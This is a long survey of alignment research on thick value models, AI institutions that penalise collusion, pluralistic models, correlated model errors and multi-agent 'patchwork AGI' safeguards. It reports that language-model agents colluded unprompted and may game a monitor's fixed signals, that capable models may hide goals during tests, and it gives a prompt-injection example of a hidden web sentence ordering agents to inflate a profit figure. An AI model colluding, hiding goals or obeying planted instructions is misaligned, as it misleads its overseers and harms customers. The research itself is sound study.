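| Robustness | Mix values with impulses and social pressure | Let in slogans, and suggestions that came from the AI itself | Exclude whatever is only a means or a habit |
| Collective values | Turn shared norms into private tastes | State a norm without its social role | Record who shares a norm and what it is for |
| Generalisation | Contain no reasons to apply elsewhere | Leave each new case to interpretation | Apply the recorded reasons to the new case |

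The last column describes what Edelman and colleagues hope for more than what anyone has achieved. The contrast with text is also less sharp than it looks in the table, because text can include reasons too. A developer who replaced "be honest" with two pages on why honesty matters and when it conflicts with kindness would have a fairly thick account of that value. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism on similar grounds, since it comes with precedents and procedures for interpreting it.

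### A test with the public

The best-developed example is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a method by Klingefjord and co-authors, several of whom also worked on full-stack alignment. Edelman and colleagues describe how it handled the question of what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." After reflection, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The method treats these criteria as the participants' values.

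Participants then compared pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would become wiser in that situation. These judgements form a graph whose arrows point toward the wiser value. An algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that the group considers wisest. Developers could then use those values to choose ChatGPT's answer, but the method does not include that step.

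In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but the figure measures whether people accepted the procedure, and a fair procedure can still produce a chatbot that gives poor advice.

Other researchers have built simulated agents that learn a group's norms from a few demonstrations, by looking for shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain. Both projects concern the lower layers of the stack, and neither tests whether a value persists once a company has to make money from it.

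### Five applications

Edelman and colleagues suggest five uses for thick models:

- *Assistants that protect a person's values.* When someone asks for help with healthy living, the assistant finds out whether she wants to enjoy being active or to improve her blood tests.
- *Agents that understand norms.* An AI moderator that bans every slur will also ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. A better moderator would ask whether the people affected could accept the rule as justified.
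- *Negotiators that look for mutual benefit.* Two agents tell each other which values they will uphold, so each has some idea how the other will behave in situations that no contract mentions.
- *An economy that rewards what people find meaningful.* Companies earn more when customers' lives improve by the customers' own standards.
- *Democratic regulation at the speed of AI.* A developer's AI might obtain permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before they can organise. AI representatives with a detailed model of the residents' values would negotiate limits immediately.

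For the economy, they propose *market intermediaries*, AI agents that negotiate on behalf of many customers and pay suppliers according to the results. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to lonely people for $10 a month. Customers stay for 20 months on average if the company designs the chatbot to keep them talking, but only eight if it designs the chatbot to help them make friends.

An intermediary acting for 50,000 customers interviews them and learns that most want a few people they can confide in. It offers the company $50 per customer, plus $260 for each customer who has such friends a year later. Suppose 10% have such friends after a year with the talkative design, and 60% do with the friend-making design.

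| Design | Revenue per customer from subscriptions | Revenue per customer from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps customers talking | 20 × $10 = $200 | $50 + 10% of $260 = $76 |
| Helps them make friends | 8 × $10 = $80 | $50 + 60% of $260 = $206 |

The company earns more from subscriptions when its customers stay lonely, but under the contract it earns more by helping them. The customers' total bill is only slightly higher than it was for the talkative chatbot, though they also pay for the interviews.

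The contract depends on a good description of friendship. If the intermediary only counted messages to other people, the chatbot could nag customers into sending more. A thick description would make this cheating harder, but it wouldn't stop the company from recruiting sociable people who were about to make friends anyway. If 60% of them succeeded with either design, the company would earn $206 for a chatbot that helped nobody. To find out what the chatbot contributed, the intermediary would need a comparison group without it. Edelman and colleagues list measurement, manipulation and the division of risk among their open questions.

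### Making compliance pay

Better descriptions of values don't help if an agent ignores them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models may acquire goals that their developers didn't intend, hide them during tests, and abandon their written principles when these get in the way. They therefore ask which environments make compliance an agent's best response, rather than which prompts and training produce compliant answers. They propose this approach for governing the kind of agent network that Tomašev and colleagues expect.

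Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. "Firms must choose their output independently" is a *norm*. Adding "or else they pay a fine" makes it a *rule*. People often obey norms out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems reliably have anything similar, so they rely entirely on penalties.

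Their institution consists of a *governance graph*, which shows the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the ways to move between them, including ways back. A public file called the *manifest* contains the rules. A program called the *Oracle* compares the agents' visible behaviour with the manifest, and another called the *Controller* applies the penalties. Neither program needs information about the agents' goals or internal workings.

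Suppose a company's sales agent can either compete and earn $100 a day or quietly divide the market with a rival's agent and earn $130. The fine for dividing the market is $200.

| Chance of detection | Average earnings from competing | Average earnings from dividing the market | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $130 | Divide |
| 10% | $100 | $130 − $20 = $110 | Divide |
| 15% | $100 | $130 − $30 = $100 | No difference |
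| 20% | $100 | $130 − $40 = $90 | Compete |

If *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the sanction and *G* the gain from breaking the rule, compliance pays better when

*pS* > *G*.

In this case, a 20% chance of a $200 fine costs $40 on average, more than the $30 gain, so the fine can deter the agent even if it doesn't care about fair markets.

False alarms make deterrence harder. Suppose the Oracle catches 20% of violations but also wrongly accuses honest agents 10% of the time. Competing now earns $80 on average and dividing the market earns $90, so the agent has an incentive to break the rule. If *q* is the chance of a false accusation, the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* > *G*.

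The sanction also has to deprive the agent of something it wants. A fine matters to an agent that pursues profit, but perhaps not to one with a hidden goal that doesn't require money. Suspension should deter agents with a wider range of goals, because a suspended agent can't use the market for anything. Still, the institution is less dependable when people don't understand an agent's goals, and Pierucci and colleagues want it partly for such agents.

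They argue that their approach also scales better. An inspector checking how agents interact in pairs would have to examine 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000, but would have to check the rules only once, however many agents there were. This seems too optimistic, since a larger group might find a more profitable scheme, and a fine that was enough for two agents might then be too small.

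### An experiment with two firms

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried this in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. In every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past quantities, prices and profits. If each firm largely left one product to the other, both could charge more. Lin and co-authors (2024) had already found that language models did this without being told to collude. When each firm could make one product more cheaply, the models divided the market in all ten reported runs.

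Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, an Oracle watched for signs of collusion and a Controller imposed penalties. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, with a minimum of $200. Agents could earn credits toward lower fines by competing again.

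The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each condition had 90 runs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and one firm's dominance of each product exceeded the levels expected if each firm had independently made its best response to the other's output.

| | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
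|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and the collusion score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The institution reduced the score in all six pairings. If the institution made no difference, all six scores would move in the same direction only about one time in 32.

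These results are good evidence that enforcement can change what agents do when a written ban doesn't, but weaker evidence that customers were better off. The Oracle checked for specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so the agents may have learned to avoid those signs in particular. Profits fell, but some of the drop was due to fines. The agents under the institution also received a notice every round stating their current status and how to recover, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

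The agents didn't behave much like the careful calculator in the sales example either. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. An agent that weighed the fines in advance would presumably have paid fewer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that real markets are much more complex than a two-firm market, and that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They want to test larger groups and firms that can communicate.

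### Institutions inside a single AI system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies similar economics to the parts of a single AI system. Chai compares today's training methods to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police officers have to supervise every interaction. He proposes dividing an AI into modules for functions such as reasoning, knowledge and rules, and having them compete for computing resources.

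Suppose one module makes up a plausible answer. The knowledge module detects that the answer conflicts with its records, and the module responsible loses resources in later rounds. If the penalties are set correctly, making up an answer takes more of a module's resources than working out the truth. Chai's paper is theoretical, and he points out how the design could fail. For instance, the modules might settle on bland, noncommittal answers because those use the fewest resources.

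Chai also admits that his framework can't determine which ethical constraints to turn into costs. A governance graph can't determine which rules to enforce either. It could enforce a ban on criticising the government as effectively as a ban on collusion.

### Whose values count

Edelman and colleagues reply that thick models restrict only the form of a value and leave its content to the people who hold it. They add that preferences aren't neutral either. Correcting preferences requires an outside standard, as Gabriel noted, and thick models make such standards explicit.

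But restricting the form of a value can change its content. A participant in the abortion study might believe that she should obey scripture because it is God's command, whether or not this helps anyone flourish. If the interview turns her belief into a concern for trusted mentors, the result is easier to combine with other people's values, possibly because it leaves out the part she cared about most. The best reply is that she does the reflecting herself and can reject the result, but the researchers still chose the questions and decided what would count as a value.

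Wa Nkongolo discusses letting the public write the principles that AI systems must obey, but the public may write vague ones. Edelman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's exercise in doing this, Collective Constitutional AI, produced the principle "The AI should be fun."

Pierucci and colleagues largely avoid the question by defining system-level alignment in terms of the preferences of "the human modellers". This was easy to do in their experiment because few people outside a cartel object to a ban on cartels. A rule about what AI agents may say in an election would be much more controversial.

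### Why a profitable company would agree

The chatbot company gains $6 per customer by accepting the intermediary's contract. If the friend-making design worked for 50% of customers instead of 60%, the contract would be worth $180 per customer, and the company would rather keep its subscriptions.

Edelman and colleagues expect intermediaries to have more bargaining power than individual customers. A company can ignore one dissatisfied customer, but it may not want to lose 50,000 at once. This works only if the customers have an alternative and are willing to leave a chatbot designed to make leaving hard. Social networks funded by advertising are a harder case, because their users pay no subscription fees for an intermediary to redirect. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that harms people, which would require legislation but not the company's consent.

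Institutional AI has the same difficulty. Average profits in the experiment were 16% lower under the institution than without governance, so firms are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. A regulator could require the institution, or the owner of an online marketplace could make it a condition of selling there. The owner might want to reassure buyers, but might also benefit from high prices if it takes a percentage of every sale. Pierucci and colleagues can at least answer companies that worry about trade secrets, because a regulator can inspect the manifest without seeing any agent's code.

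### When someone captures the rules

Once an institution controls what AI agents can earn, companies have a reason to influence it. One setting in the experiment allowed a fined firm relief only if an index of concentration was no higher than 0.65. The index adds the squares of the firms' market shares, so with two firms, the larger one can have at most about 77% of a product's market. If lobbyists got the limit raised to 0.90, a firm could have about 95% and still qualify, even with the Oracle and the Controller working perfectly.

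Pierucci and colleagues rely mainly on publicity for protection. Anyone can read the manifest, and a permanent log records each action the institution takes. In the experiment, the software also computed a digital fingerprint of the rules, which would reveal any change to them. These measures make secret capture harder, but industries often capture regulators in public, through technical changes that few people read.

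Another protection is to divide power. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separate branches for making rules, carrying out tasks and judging the results. This would stop a single agent from writing its own rules and approving its own work, though one company could still influence all three branches. The working paper comes from a blockchain foundation that promotes its own token.

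Chai accepts that regulators and designers will sometimes serve their own interests, and aims for a system that people can correct. They should be able to see how it is working, notice when it drifts, and get a response when they adjust it. But a captured regulator doesn't want to make the correction, so the customers who pay too much would have to notice the change from 0.65 to 0.90, understand it, and find another authority willing to reverse it. The AI representatives that Edelman and colleagues imagine might do this for them within minutes. Edelman and colleagues also leave open how such representatives could stay democratically legitimate while acting too fast for people to supervise.

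## Many models with different values

When one set of rules governs every AI agent, whoever takes control of them gains power over everyone. Some researchers would rather have a range of models with different values, so that people who dislike one can switch to another. No single model would have to satisfy everyone, and nobody would need a voting rule that combines all of humanity's values. Impossibility theorems suggest such a rule is hard to find. This approach works only if the models' values really differ, and the people who get to choose a model benefit most.

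### Three kinds of pluralism in one model

One model can also serve people who disagree, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to move his frail mother into a care home when she wants to stay in her own house.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives every reasonable answer. It explains the case for respecting her wishes, the case for keeping her safe, and the case for having her live with him. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
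- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody has chosen. If he asks for a Confucian view, the answer gives great weight to his duties as a son.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60% of Canadians would leave the mother at home, so does the model in 60% of conversations.

All three have drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a generous standard can make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a mainstream one. Steering also requires limits on the perspectives people may choose, and a broad label such as "Confucian" can reduce a varied group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting a survey, but the man probably doesn't want his advice chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues add that one model may not be able to satisfy all three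 definitions at once.

They also found signs that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. For one version of Google's Gemma model, the distance between its answers and those of Americans in surveys rose from 0.36 before the training to 0.52 after it, where zero means a perfect match. This is probably because the training aims at average preferences. These models are now old, and developers have since tried to build pluralism in. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to smaller ones that represent particular communities. The paper's own method is to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

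It can be hard to tell whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models make decisions for different organisations. In one domain, models got similar numbers of decisions right even though some matched the organisation's decision process much more closely than others. A hospital that checked only the decisions might not notice that its model was applying somebody else's values.

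### Pluralism across all the models in use

*Ecosystem pluralism* is variety across all the models people use. The individual models don't have to be pluralistic. The man's assistant could always put safety first and his sister's could always put independence first, so the family would hear both views.

Conversely, if every company sold the same Overton-pluralistic model, each user would hear many opinions, but one developer would have decided for everybody which opinions were reasonable. The family would have no other model to turn to if that developer had left out the answer they needed.

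### The case for many models

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that much alignment research relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. It gives Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example, which is a little unfair, since he planned for wishes that still conflicted. More importantly, the paper argues that people already live together without needing to share values. Drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws, and someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because the procedure was valid.

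They also make an argument that doesn't depend on deep moral disagreement. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians write, but unacceptable from one that answers technical questions for a bank's customers. If a single system has to work in both settings without knowing which it is in, its developers will make it bland enough for the bank, and making it more intelligent wouldn't make it more useful to the comedians.

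Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend many specialised systems. Developers would give these systems more information about their setting, communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and the systems would keep learning from feedback. Authority would be *polycentric*, meaning that users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each make some decisions. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal needs strong privacy protection, since the information about settings could include a user's location and social role.

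*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from a different starting point. (Krier is an author of both papers.) It argues that AI should help people live well, not only avoid harming them. But people disagree about what a good life is, and the paper argues that any central definition would become paternalistic or authoritarian. It proposes a market in which people buy a model's values separately from its abilities. A parent could get a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum could set the strictness of the AI agents it hosts, much as its moderators set rules for members. Any group could leave, or copy a set of norms and change it.

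### What everyone would still have to share

Leibo and colleagues propose that the company supplying a base model keep some basic safety limits in it, whatever other developers build on top. They rely on courts and legislatures to settle conflicts between communities, and on widely held norms such as the condemnation of war crimes. They also want institutions strong enough to stop any one group, human or AI, from dominating the rest.

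The market described in *Positive Alignment* needs technical standards so that agents with different values can deal with each other, and arbitration when they clash. It also needs auditors, because a parent can't easily check whether a homeschooling package upholds the values on its label. Laukkonen and colleagues would base all this on values that are at least compatible with liberty and pluralism. They admit that this isn't neutral, since some traditions put authority or collective stability first. A community that follows such a tradition could have its own model, but it couldn't have the kind of society it wants.

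So the proposals still require agreement, though more on rules for living together than on how to live. That kind of agreement may be easier to reach, but Leibo and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that broad goals are easy to agree on. Nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction, yet any actual plan requires deciding which sacrifices are acceptable and who will make them, and some cultures put sacred values above survival.

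### When every system rejects the same person

Another benefit of variety is that systems need not all make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *outcome homogenisation* for the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker.

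Suppose ten employers each use an AI system to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of the suitable ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If everyone on Earth applied, the expected number of such people would be less than one. If the ten systems are identical, the chance is one in ten. Each system is exactly as accurate in both cases, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

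Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all ten reject anyone with a long career gap, which describes 5% of suitable applicants, and make their other mistakes independently.

| Errors | Rejected by all ten, per million suitable applicants |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 |
| About half shared | 50,000 |
| All shared | 100,000 |

In the middle case, an eleventh employer with the same kind of system would help almost none of the 50,000. One way to measure homogenisation is to divide the share of applicants whom every employer rejects by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. This ratio is 1 for independent systems and a billion for ten identical ones. For two identical systems it is only 10, so ratios are comparable only between groups with the same number of systems.

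Bommasani and colleagues tested whether decision-makers who share components, such as training data, produce more homogeneous outcomes. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared *foundation model*, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, because the effect depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. Toups and co-authors (2023) then reported homogeneous outcomes among machine learning systems already in use.

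### How similar are today's models?

Large language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. If this continues, competition to build better models may make them less varied.

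Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same kind of job. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got no interview, so the existing variety among models gave many more applicants a chance.

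Homogenisation even had some advantages for applicants in a second simulation, where 30 firms each hired one of 60 people. The number of jobs was fixed, so similar models affected who was hired but not how many. When all the firms used the same model, they competed for the same people, who could then pick the employers they liked best. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. Varied systems therefore favour people who have time to send many applications.

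Newer studies point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging *n* forecasts with correlation *r* is as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

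In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about 0.003% of the questions. Some of the questions probably had a tempting wrong answer, which might have misled human lawyers too.

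### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Requests with many good answers are a better test of variety in values than questions with one right answer, such as what Colombian law is, where everyone wants models to agree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 such open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from the same company gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

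Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 70% to 72%. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 80%, the threshold for strong similarity. In the original study, about 61% of pairs from the same model did so, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so there is still a real effect, though a smaller one than the original comparison suggested.

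The river metaphor also appeared in 90% of the original answers about time, so the models did converge on it. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

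Part of the sameness is easy to change. Schaeffer and colleagues told models either to write as a poet known for startling images or to work out which metaphor most models would choose and avoid it. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A company could add such instructions without its users having to do anything. These results don't measure moral variety directly, and models that use more varied metaphors about time could still give identical advice about the care home.

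### Would a market supply more variety?

Companies may have little reason to serve a minority. Suppose 70% of customers want a model with one set of values and 30% want another. Suppose also that customers divide equally among the companies that offer what they want, and buy nothing if nobody does. Two companies that both serve the majority get 35% of customers each. Either would fall to 30% by switching to the minority, so neither switches. A third company would get only 23% by joining them, so it serves the minority. A community that made up 3% of customers would not be served until a 33rd company entered the market, and very few companies can afford to train a leading model.

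The best argument for selling values separately is that a charity can afford to serve 3% of customers, or far fewer, if it only has to adapt an existing model. But all the packages might then run on the same two or three base models. They could differ in values and still share mistakes, including any that the base models learned from their training data. Making it cheaper to offer different values may therefore not make errors any more varied.

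The owners of the base models would also decide how much variety to allow. Laukkonen and colleagues complain that "a handful of scientists" largely determine the values of leading models today. They describe an OpenAI survey that asked more than a thousand people how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some policies in response but rejected proposals such as custom political content because of the risks. Rejecting them may have been wise, but one company made that decision for all its customers. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that governments license independent regulators to oversee developers. They also expect most experiments to use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain.

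### Communities that want something harmful

Open-weight models reduce the power that a few suppliers hold, but they also weaken the safety limits that Leibo and colleagues want suppliers to maintain. A group that wanted propaganda to recruit people for ethnic violence could download a model and retrain it to remove the limits. Police and courts would have to deal with the group as they would if its members had written the propaganda themselves, although AI could let them produce much more.

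Less extreme cases are harder. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers refuse to steer models toward things like hate speech, but concede that any list of forbidden perspectives will be partly arbitrary. A strict religious community might want an assistant that discourages members from leaving. Its members have agreed to the assistant, and most people would defend their right to live by their faith. But the freedom to leave is meant to protect members who change their minds, and it protects them less if their main source of advice argues against leaving. One possible rule would require every assistant to explain how to switch to another if a user asks.

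### Neighbours with no facts in common

People who use different models may also stop agreeing about facts. Suppose a village is arguing over whether to close its only bridge for repairs. If some residents' assistants put safety first and others put local shops first, the residents can still negotiate a compromise, perhaps closing the bridge only at night. If half the assistants say the bridge is cracked and the other half say it isn't, the residents have much less to negotiate about.

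The obvious reply is to let models differ about values but not about facts. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions allow this, because they separate answers that can be conclusively verified from those that are only reasonable. This reply is harder for Leibo and colleagues to adopt, because they regard standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities, and they don't assume that people will converge on questions of any kind. They do accept that better information can settle some disputes, and an engineer's report on the bridge would presumably count as such information. For now, the studies of correlated errors suggest that the villagers' assistants would probably agree about the bridge, though they might all be wrong.

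### People who chose no model

A landlord who picks a model to screen tenants can find one that suits him, and the tenants have no say, just as the people downstream had no say in what the paint company's AI did. LaCroix makes this point about predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least ability to correct the system. Even the homeschooling package has this problem, because the parent chooses it and the child has to learn from it.

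Leibo and colleagues accept that communities often impose their norms on outsiders. One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation. These can work when the people affected know what happened and have the means to object, as a refused couple might, but a rental applicant may never learn that a model rejected her, or why.

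Variety among models can still help a rental applicant a little. If one landlord's model wrongly rejects her, another's may not, unless both make the same mistake. If they do, she needs a rule that binds every landlord, such as a right to have a person reconsider her application.

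## General intelligence that arises from networks of narrower agents

Models can differ in their skills as well as their values. One may be good at searching, another at reading documents and another at writing code, and together they may manage work that none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly the ability to do most mental work as well as a typical person, could first appear in such a group. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In their December 2025 paper, since revised, they argue that safety researchers have mostly prepared for a single general system and neglected this alternative, though they don't claim that AGI will arrive this way.

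### Four agents and a financial report

Their example is a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. A then turns everything into a summary. A is an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns work to others and combines the results.

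A network like this needs a common format for requests and results, and agents with complementary skills and *affordances* (what their tools and permissions allow them to do). The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI systems to data sources, provides part of this format. Once agents can find and hire each other, a new specialist's skill becomes available to every orchestrator that can reach it. If someone offers a good legal agent, a network that writes financial reports might start drafting merger contracts too. With enough additions, the network could do most desk work, even though no company had set out to build AGI.

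Price is the main reason to expect specialists at all, since most tasks don't need the best model. Suppose a leading general model charges $2 for the report and gets it right 90% of the time. The four narrow agents charge 30 cents between them, and each does its part correctly 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the report, the network succeeds 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5% of the time. When a spoiled report costs the customer *m* dollars, the average total cost is

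- single model: 2 + 0.10*m*
- network: 0.30 + 0.185*m*

The two are equal when *m* is about $20. Below that, the customer should hire the network, so cheap specialists might take over newsletters long before audits.

### Drexler's AI services

A well-known precedent is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task such as translation. Some of the services build new ones when a customer needs something that no existing service can do. The whole collection is then as capable as a general intelligence, even if no component has goals beyond its own task. In slides from a January talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He called the model mostly descriptive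 and partly prescriptive, because he thought AI was already developing this way and that people would be safer if it continued to.

Drexler argued against the assumption that superintelligence has to be a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. He still expected other risks, including misuse, addictive products, and services that begin to behave like an agent when combined, and he wanted more research on preventing the last of these. Tomašev and colleagues make that risk their central worry. They are also more concerned about collusion among advanced AI systems, which Drexler thought people could readily prevent. In experiments by Lin and co-authors, language models divided a market between them without being told to, which suggests that preventing collusion would take at least some effort.

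### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | Purpose | Example for the financial report |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make safe behaviour pay and keep harm from spreading | Each agent has a verified owner and puts up a bond, which it loses if it invents figures |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that are reliable individually | C ignores instructions that somebody has hidden in a filing |
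| Monitoring and oversight | Notice problems that the rules didn't prevent | Investigators trace a false figure back to the agent that introduced it |
| Regulation | Supply outside authority and assign liability | A court decides who compensates an investor who relied on the report |

Suppose a company hides a sentence on its website telling any AI agent that reads it to double the profit figure it reports. C should ignore the sentence. If it doesn't, A might discover the error before paying, because the payment depends on a *smart contract*, a program that releases money only when the work meets agreed conditions. Ordinary smart contracts can't judge whether a report is sound, so this one would rely on an AI judge. Tomašev and colleagues point out that somebody could deceive the judge too. If the judge misses the error, investigators still have a tamper-proof log of who sent what to whom,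 and C's bond goes to the customer.

Safety checks also cost money. If C's checks raise its price from five cents to six, an orchestrator that can't tell careful agents from careless ones will hire a cheaper rival, and careful agents will go out of business. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. They concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, which a certifier would have to do. They also describe many of their measures as undeveloped.

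### A fee on redundant data

One of the more detailed mechanisms is a fee for adding entries to a database that many agents share. Without a fee, an agent might fill the database with unverified summaries and near-copies of existing entries, making everyone else's searches slower and less accurate while losing nothing itself. Economists would recommend this kind of fee, called a *Pigouvian tax*, because it charges those who harm others for the harm they do. Software would compare each new entry with verified ones already in the database, and charge more the closer they were in meaning.

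Suppose a complete duplicate costs the other agents a total of 2 cents. The agent that posts it earns 1 cent because orchestrators see its name more often. The fee is 2 cents multiplied by the redundant share of the entry.

| New entry | Redundant share | Fee | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of an old summary | 95% | 1.9 cents | −0.9 cents |
| Old figures with some new analysis | 50% | 1.0 cent | 0 |
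| Figures from a new filing | 10% | 0.2 cents | 0.8 cents |

Without the fee, the agent would earn a cent for any of the three, and copies are the easiest to produce. The fee makes finding something new its best option.

But a second agent might check a company's revenue independently, get the same number, and record it. The second entry is almost entirely redundant but still useful, because it makes the first more trustworthy. The fee discourages such entries. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some redundancy may be desirable, and say the software would need a separate way of estimating the value of information for each kind of problem. Whoever designed those estimates would strongly influence what agents could afford to tell each other.

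### Circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues want markets in which agents deal with each other to have *circuit breakers*, like those that suspend trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Software would monitor the market for a sudden rise in transactions, a group of agents taking over some resource, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly. A mild response would make transactions more expensive or limit how often certain agents could send requests. In the most serious cases, the breaker would pause all nonessential activity, and the market would reopen only after someone worked out what had happened.

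Circuit breakers matter because agents can react to each other much faster than people can. Suppose a false report of a bankruptcy makes one agent sell its shares, and each sale leads two more agents to sell a second later. After ten seconds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new sales a second, enough to trip a breaker set at 1,000. If a person takes ten seconds longer to stop the selling, the rate reaches about a million sales a second.

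Agents that know a trigger's limit can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to change over time and be hidden from the agents. Hiding them conflicts with Pierucci and colleagues' reliance on public rules to expose tampering, because outsiders can't notice that a regulator has raised a limit they can't see. Auditors deal with a similar problem by publishing the accounting rules but not which invoices they will check. For agents, an independent body that could inspect the hidden triggers might expose tampering without revealing the limits.

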